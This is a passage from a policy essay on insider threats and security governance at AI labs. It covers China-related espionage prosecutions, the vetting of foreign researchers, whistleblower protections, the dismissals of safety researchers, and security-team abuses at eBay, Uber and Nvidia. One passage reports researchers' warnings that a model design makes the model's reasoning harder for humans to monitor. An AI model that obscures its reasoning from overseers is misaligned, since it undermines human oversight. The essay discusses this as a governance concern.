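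In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published the most detailed count, which listed 77 cases against nearly 150 people, almost 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been found guilty. That share understates the prosecutors' success, because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, out of reach. A more serious problem for the program is that only 19 of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law against stealing trade secrets. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding on official forms.

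Several of those cases failed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later after concluding they couldn't prove it. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, after an FBI agent admitted at trial that he had given the university false information about Hu's ties to China's military. In July 2024, an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction against Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas.

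The initiative also had successes. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to get jet-engine secrets from an engineer at GE Aviation by inviting him to give a talk in China. The FBI worked with the company and the engineer to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. A judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Investigators in that case followed a spy's actions and got help from the Chinese-born employee he had approached, whereas in the failed academic cases they often started with a scientist's links to China and looked for a crime.

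A lab that hires former FBI agents should ask what kinds of cases they worked on. A company doesn't have to prove its suspicions to a jury, so an investigator who repeats the mistakes of the Hu case may never learn he was wrong.

### Whether suspicion drives researchers away

Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues studied the China Initiative's effects in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had felt pressure to leave the United States. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent said they now avoided applying for them. Yet 89 percent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

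The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, helped run the survey, and frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer it. Xie and colleagues also used publication records, which don't have that problem. They found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose sharply after 2018, although the pandemic and better jobs in China probably contributed. In a separate 2021 survey of university researchers, cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 percent of those who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

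AI researchers may be less likely than other scientists to leave because of a hostile climate, since 87 of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang tracked stayed in America. They could earn far more there than most professors, and few of them depended on federal grants once they had moved to companies. A hostile climate may have a larger effect on people who haven't come yet. Sheehan and Zhuang found signs that a growing number of talented Chinese researchers were choosing to stay in China from the start.

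Yao Shunyu, a physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025, is the best-known departure from a frontier lab. He wrote that his strong disagreement with Anthropic's anti-China statements accounted for about 40 percent of his decision. That month, the company had described China as an adversarial nation when it barred Chinese-owned firms from its products. Yao kept his other reasons private because they involved internal information.

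He objected to the company's public language and didn't say that its security staff had mistreated him. He left Anthropic but stayed in the United States, where he joined another lab. His departure is a useful warning for security teams that write training material about "the Chinese threat" for a company with many Chinese employees.

Visa trouble probably drives away more people than suspicion from colleagues does. *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 69 percent of AI researchers in the United States called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good research. Since then, the Trump administration has added a $100,000 fee to some H-1B petitions.

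### Whether to exclude foreign nationals

The case for excluding foreign researchers is strongest for citizens of China and other rival states. Paul Dabbar, a former Energy Department official, told a Senate hearing that Chinese law obliges citizens to hand over information when the state demands it (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). An honest researcher with parents in Beijing could face that demand years after a lab hired her, and no background check can rule that out because she would have done nothing wrong at the time of the check.

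Dabbar asked senators to consider barring citizens of adversary countries from all 17 of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The three that work on nuclear weapons already have such a ban. Senator Mike Lee, who chaired the hearing, argued that China had recruited scientists from the department's laboratories who now help it build weapons.

Lee's argument covers a risk that vetting can't address. A researcher can learn how to train a frontier model, resign, return to China and use what he remembers, without copying a file. Trade-secret law may forbid some of this, but an American court can do little about it once he is there. Keeping him out of the lab would prevent this only if he didn't learn the same things elsewhere.

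In remarks that Mint republished, Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, said that a spy doesn't need to steal an AI company's model, because it is already valuable to know what the company is working on and who its partners are. She is right that such information is valuable, as the OpenAI recordings suggest. But an American employee can pass it on as easily as a foreign one, and in the quoted remarks she doesn't say which foreigners she would exclude, or from what.

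Senator Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat at the hearing, replied that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who came from Italy and Germany, had helped build the atomic bomb while America was at war with both countries. Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer for East Asia, took a position between the two senators. She said China deliberately exploits its diaspora, and current defenses are too narrow because they focus on intelligence officers and illegal acts. She also said the United States must protect the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity.

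Khawam and Schnabel's graded vetting would screen people by their contacts and conduct, as one of the State Department's arms rules does. Kraus likewise recommends better vetting and cybersecurity instead of immigration limits. He adds that Chinese labs are already so close to American ones that they could gain only a limited amount by copying.

Judging people by their conduct may reveal a problem too late. Ding had already begun copying files when a Beijing startup offered him a job, so a lab that takes this approach has to keep watching people after it hires them.

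Civil-liberties and Asian American groups, including the ACLU and Asian Americans Advancing Justice, opposed the China Initiative and have resisted attempts to revive it. The House of Representatives voted in September 2024 to create a similar program, but the Senate did not pass the bill. The groups mainly object that investigators who start from ancestry or nationality interpret ordinary behavior as evidence, treating a call home as a foreign contact or a guest lecture as recruitment.

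An often-cited case is that of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked at Los Alamos. The government suspected him of giving China nuclear secrets and held him in solitary confinement for nine months. In 2000 it dropped 58 of its 59 charges, and the judge apologized to him. Lee's citizenship and security clearance had not protected him from suspicion.

This objection also applies to Khawam and Schnabel's plan, since almost every Chinese researcher has the kind of family contacts they propose to examine. Follow-up questions can reduce the unfairness but not remove it, because Chinese intelligence services, unlike Canadian ones, put pressure on people through their families.

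A broad ban on employing foreign nationals seems unwise. It would remove hundreds of honest researchers for each spy, send some of them to competitors abroad, and leave every disloyal citizen in place. The argument for exclusion is much stronger for the few dozen people who can copy a frontier model's weights, since a lab could fill those jobs without losing its best researchers. But a lab can't lawfully reserve them for citizens unless Congress or the executive branch requires it. A published rule would at least let employees know in advance whether they could hold these jobs.

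## Staff trust, dissent and control of the security team

Employees other than Chinese-born researchers may also come to fear a lab's security team. Monitoring that catches someone sending secrets to a foreign government also catches someone who talks to a journalist, a regulator or a colleague about safety. The two can look the same in the logs, because both opened sensitive documents and then messaged somebody.

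A lab has good reasons to stop employees from disclosing some information. An employee who warns the public about a dangerous model may reveal how it works, which could help foreign competitors. But a leak can also embarrass executives without helping any competitor, and a security team can use the same tools to trace both kinds.

### How government tells a leak from a warning

US intelligence agencies distinguish whistleblowing from leaking mainly by whom the employee tells. An employee who believes the agency is breaking the law may take classified evidence to its inspector general, a watchdog who works inside the agency but also reports to Congress. Giving the same evidence to a newspaper can be a crime. For the most serious complaints, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the claim seems credible, and the agency's head then has 7 days to pass the complaint to the congressional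 intelligence committees. The agency may not punish the employee for making the complaint, for example by revoking a security clearance.

In practice the separation can fail. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate a wasteful surveillance program, and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010 with keeping secret documents. Their case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanor. President Trump also dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge who found that he had broken the law did not reinstate them.

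No lab has an equivalent to an inspector general who reports to Congress. A lab can set up an anonymous hotline, as OpenAI has, or let a board committee hear complaints, but both are part of the company.

Outside evaluators come closer to the role of an inspector general. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems. Anthropic told employees to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as the design of its models. OpenAI ran a similar pilot, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. An inspector general's report can also contain redactions, but Congress can usually see the full version.

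### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

He gave a longer account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent it to some board members. He said management was angry, HR gave him a formal warning, and someone in HR called his worry about Chinese spying racist. When OpenAI fired him months later, he said, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

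He also said he had removed sensitive details from the brainstorming document before sharing it, and that asking outsiders for comments was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he considered public knowledge.

OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation". It disputed his description of its security, including the 2023 breach of its messaging system. It said it had dealt with the breach and reported it to the board before he joined.

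Other employees' warnings support his complaint about security. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays NDTV's account, based on five sources, that staff warned managers and the board about weak internal security even before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They said anyone with access to the source code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores.

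This evidence does not settle why he lost his job. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI had a reason to discipline him for sharing the document but punished him more harshly out of annoyance about the memo. The best test would be to compare his treatment with that of employees who had shared similar documents but had not complained to the board, but OpenAI has not published that comparison.

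### The Signal chats

A similar dispute began in 2026. A September article described the design of Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for humans to follow. OpenAI looked for the source and suspected three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

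OpenAI's security staff called three safety researchers to meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set messages in Signal, an encrypted app, to disappear. OpenAI fired all three on October 1. It told The Wall Street Journal that they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* adds that the company spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

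The researchers deny responsibility for the leak. They say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. They also say they had warned colleagues about designs that make models harder to monitor. Korbak said OpenAI told him he had dealt with a third party "through unsanctioned channels".

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because they have other uses, such as protecting a conversation if somebody steals the phone. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told House members that he had exchanged them with President Trump. OpenAI may have stronger evidence that it can't publish without revealing the design it wants to protect. If so, it could still have shown it to the three people it accused, who presumably already knew about the design.

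Wang worries that employees will now be afraid to tell auditors what is going on. The risk is greatest for model design, the subject that started the dispute, because Anthropic's staff aren't allowed to discuss it with METR. An employee who thinks a new design is dangerous therefore needs an approved way to raise the concern with someone other than the managers who chose the design.

### Searching for leakers with AI

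OpenAI reportedly uses ChatGPT to look for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarizes a February 2026 report in The Information. When a news story about the company appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. It finds files or channels that contain the same information and lists who had access to them.

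This claim comes from a single unnamed source, who didn't say whether the system had caught anyone. There is no public evidence that OpenAI used it on the three researchers. But such a system would be easy to build and useful, since a person would need weeks to search that many messages.

A tool for identifying leakers would produce leads at best. If 300 people could open a document and one of them leaked it, a list of 10 suspects would still include at least nine innocent people. The list will also tend to include whoever wrote most about the subject, so a leak about safety will cast suspicion on the safety team. The real leaker may have heard the information at lunch and not be on the list at all.

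OpenAI has confirmed using its models in one investigation, into the recorder in its conference room. Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee* quotes Adam Pilton, a security adviser, who thinks people did the main work. He also says that if the chatbot questions cited by prosecutors went to ChatGPT, OpenAI may have had the conversation on its own servers. Neither the company nor the prosecutors have named the chatbot.

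Few other employers hold as many of their employees' private thoughts as an AI lab, whose staff may ask its chatbot about an illness, a divorce or whether to call a lawyer about their boss. A lab should treat those conversations like any other customer's and keep its investigators out of them unless a court or an emergency requires access.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is the first state law written to protect whistleblowers at frontier labs. It bars labs from punishing certain employees for reporting either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

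The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates, and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter. If the employee accuses a director or officer, the developer doesn't have to tell that person about the report.

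An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. This demanding standard addresses the kind of mixed motive that Aschenbrenner alleged.

California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a contractor, or a product engineer who discovers a danger. An older state law covers employees generally, but only if they reasonably believe that somebody has broken a law or regulation, and many dangerous decisions at an AI lab are legal.

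Federal law adds some protections for staff who report wrongdoing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking. Companies may not stop staff from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. If a lab goes public, its employees also gain the whistleblower protections that Congress passed after the Enron fraud. These would cover an employee who reported the company because they believed it had lied to investors about its security.

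No federal statute specifically protects a person who reports that a lawful AI system is dangerous. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to provide that protection. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and it expressly includes reports of security failures that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI. A memo like Aschenbrenner's would closely fit that description. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

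| Whom the employee tells | At an intelligence agency | At a frontier lab in California |
|---|---|---|
| A manager or internal watchdog | Protection for reports of wrongdoing | Protection for reports of lawbreaking and, for some safety staff, of catastrophic risk |
| Outside authorities | Protection for reports that reach Congress by the set route | Protection on the same terms |
| An independent safety researcher | None for classified information, and possible prosecution | Usually none |
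| A journalist | None for classified information, and possible prosecution | Usually none, except for talk about pay or working conditions |

Even under today's rules, the document Aschenbrenner sent to outsiders would have had a weaker claim to protection than his memo to the board. Korbak, Balesni and Wang's conversations outside the company would also have a weaker claim, though their internal warnings could qualify for protection.

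California also generally bars employers from asking staff to reveal private messages, but an employer may ask for messages it reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation. A request to see one conversation with a named person fits that exception better than a request to unlock a whole phone, which may hold messages to a doctor or lawyer.

### When a warning reaches the security team

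Suppose an engineer reports anonymously that one person can copy model weights without a second approval, and attaches a document she was not supposed to open. The security team should close the gap first. It should then pass the report to a lawyer or compliance officer who doesn't work for the team, because the complaint is partly about the team's work.

The security team should not try to identify her. If investigators later learn who she is and want to discipline her over the document, someone outside the team should decide, after reviewing what happened to others who opened files without permission. Ignoring the breach entirely would encourage people to excuse any theft by attaching a complaint, but punishing her more harshly than the others would discourage staff from reporting security gaps.

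The security team also needs to know in advance which contacts are legitimate. A list of regulators, evaluators and lawyers whom staff may contact without permission would let investigators exclude those conversations from their searches. Labs could publish the list internally and include it in the training that warns employees about strangers.

### What went wrong at eBay and Uber

In August 2019, members of eBay's security department set out to frighten Ina and David Steiner, a Massachusetts couple whose newsletter criticized the company. They sent live cockroaches, a funeral wreath and a bloody pig mask to the couple's home, threatened them on Twitter, and flew in from California to follow them. When the local police investigated, team members lied and deleted messages.

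Seven people pleaded guilty. A judge sentenced James Baugh, the senior security director who led the campaign, to 57 months in prison. Philip Cooke, a former police captain on the team, received 18 months. In January 2024, eBay admitted the facts in an agreement with prosecutors, paid a $3 million criminal penalty and accepted an outside monitor for three years.

Devin Wenig, then eBay's chief executive, had messaged another executive about when to "take her down", meaning Ina Steiner. The Steiners alleged in a civil suit that senior executives were responsible for the harassment. Wenig denied knowing about it, and prosecutors did not charge him. eBay's own investigation found that his messages were inappropriate, but it found no evidence that he had known of the campaign in advance or approved it.

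Angry executives at eBay could complain about a critic directly to the people who ran surveillance, and nobody outside the department had to approve its response. A rule requiring a company lawyer to approve any operation against an outsider would probably have stopped the trip to Massachusetts. Baugh might have lied to the lawyer, as he later lied to investigators, but he would have had to invent a threat that justified the flights.

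The record on Uber's intelligence unit, whose staff included a former CIA officer, is less certain. In May 2017, a lawyer for Richard Jacobs, a former manager there, alleged in a 37-page letter to Uber that the unit had spied on competitors, stolen trade secrets, and used disappearing messages to avoid leaving evidence. Uber agreed to pay Jacobs and his lawyer $7.5 million.

The letter surfaced that November in a lawsuit between Uber and Waymo, Google's self-driving-car sister company. Jacobs, under oath, backed away from some of its claims, and the companies settled in February 2018 before a jury could rule. Uber said it had not substantiated all the allegations, or any of those about Waymo. But its new legal chief told staff to stop any surveillance of individuals, which suggests there had been some.

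A jury did convict Joseph Sullivan, the security chief whose department included the unit, but for concealing a 2016 data breach. Hackers had stolen data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. While the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's security, Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement that falsely said they had taken no data. He received three years' probation for obstructing the commission and concealing a crime, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

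Legal advice alone would not have prevented this, since Sullivan was a former federal prosecutor and a lawyer on his team helped with the agreement. The company's general counsel didn't know about the payment. A duty to report every serious breach to her and the board would have brought the decision to people who had less to lose by disclosing the breach. For the unit's other alleged conduct, the missing control was a record of its work that its members couldn't erase.

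### Who watches the leadership

The security teams at eBay and Uber had too much freedom, whereas Nvidia's may have been unable to restrain the company's leader, Jensen Huang. According to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026), The New York Times reported on October 29, 2026 that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. US officials also suspect Megaspeed, where she had worked, of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Nvidia's spokesman called Jensen Huang's contacts with her "not unusual or unexpected".

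Huang told the board that the relationship was not improper, according to a Wired report relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026). On November 8 he admitted to staff that he had been unfaithful, and the board opened an independent investigation. Three days later the Times reported a second relationship, with an executive who worked directly for him. Nvidia announced his resignation on November 12.

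The claim that Alice Huang is a spy remains unproven. China denies it, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?*. The same article describes a classified March 2026 memo, based on a CIA report, that warned senior officials about the relationship. One former official said some of Trump's national security staff wanted to destroy Huang's influence over the president. That is a reason to be careful with leaks about the intelligence, though it doesn't make the intelligence wrong.

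The board brought Huang back on November 23, days after rejecting his offer to return. Vice President JD Vance had obtained assurances for the board that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat and that he faced no criminal charges. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with his candor. Their investigation into whether a foreign service had targeted him was still going on.

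The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate hearing on December 3 that the sexual relationship began in late 2024 and ended in early 2026. He said he had not raised either of his affairs with the directors himself. He had known about government investigations of Megaspeed since sometime in 2024. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang couldn't remember when he found out about the ban.

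Teter had testified to two House committees the day before. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes lawmakers who said Teter contradicted Jensen Huang. According to one of them, Teter also said that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's relations with China's government. These sessions were closed, so the public has only the lawmakers' accounts.

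In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang repeated that he had not believed she was a spy and said he had never given her confidential information. He also said US officials had never warned him about her, although they had discussed the matter among themselves for months.

If Nvidia's chief executive was in a secret relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer under investigation, he had an ordinary conflict of interest, whether or not she was a spy. A rule requiring him to disclose such a relationship to the directors would have let them keep him out of decisions about Megaspeed. He might have ignored the rule, as people having affairs often do, but other employees who knew would have had somewhere to report it.

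Nobody has established what the security team knew. Loizos, in *Where was Nvidia’s security team?*, notes that Nvidia's security chief left in August for health reasons and that no public evidence connects his departure to the affair. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Security Accused of Pressuring Witness Who Filmed Jensen Huang* relays a claim from the Times that Huang's bodyguards isolated a bystander who had filmed him being affectionate with the Nvidia executive, and asked the person to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, security staff helped keep the board from learning something it needed to know.

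Kathy Lavinder, a recruiter, told Reuters that "security teams don't have a veto", which is how most companies work. A veto over a chief executive's friendships would also be intolerable and easy to abuse. A security chief needs the narrower power to tell the directors about a risk without asking the chief executive first.

Nvidia's reforms are incomplete. The board has set up a committee on national security and export controls, but Huang told senators that the chief security officer will now report directly to him. That should help with budgets, but it makes it harder to investigate Huang unless the security chief can also go to the committee.

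### Choices in designing control

A lab has to decide whom its security team reports to. A team under the head of engineering can fix systems quickly but will struggle to question engineers' decisions, while one under the general counsel may think mostly about lawsuits. The choice matters less if the security chief also regularly meets a board committee without other executives present, and if only that committee can dismiss the chief. When the suspect is a senior executive, the directors should hire outside lawyers to run the investigation.

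Before investigators read someone's messages, a lawyer outside the team should approve the reason, the people covered and the dates. Waiting for approval will sometimes take too long. Linwei Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing, and a thief can copy files before a lawyer responds. Investigators could cut off access or preserve evidence immediately, since neither requires reading private conversations, and get approval before going further.

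Every search should leave a record, which the investigator can't alter, of who searched, what they looked at and why. Company lawyers may resist, because a court can order the lab to hand over such records. But the lab can also use them to show that a dismissal had nothing to do with a safety complaint, which SB 53 may require it to prove.

Before dismissing an accused employee, a lab should tell them the substance of the accusation and let them answer it to someone who didn't investigate the case. An exception makes sense when the FBI asks for secrecy or the employee might destroy evidence, though the lab can then suspend them and hold the hearing later. Hearings will occasionally help a guilty employee work out how the security team caught them, but they would have let Korbak, Balesni and Wang respond to specific claims before losing their jobs.

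Directors need figures on the security team's investigations as well as accounts of espionage. Each quarter, the security chief could tell them how many people the team investigated, how many of those turned out to be innocent, and how many had raised a safety concern in the previous year. If people who raised concerns make up a much larger share of those investigated than of the staff, the directors should have someone outside the company read the files.
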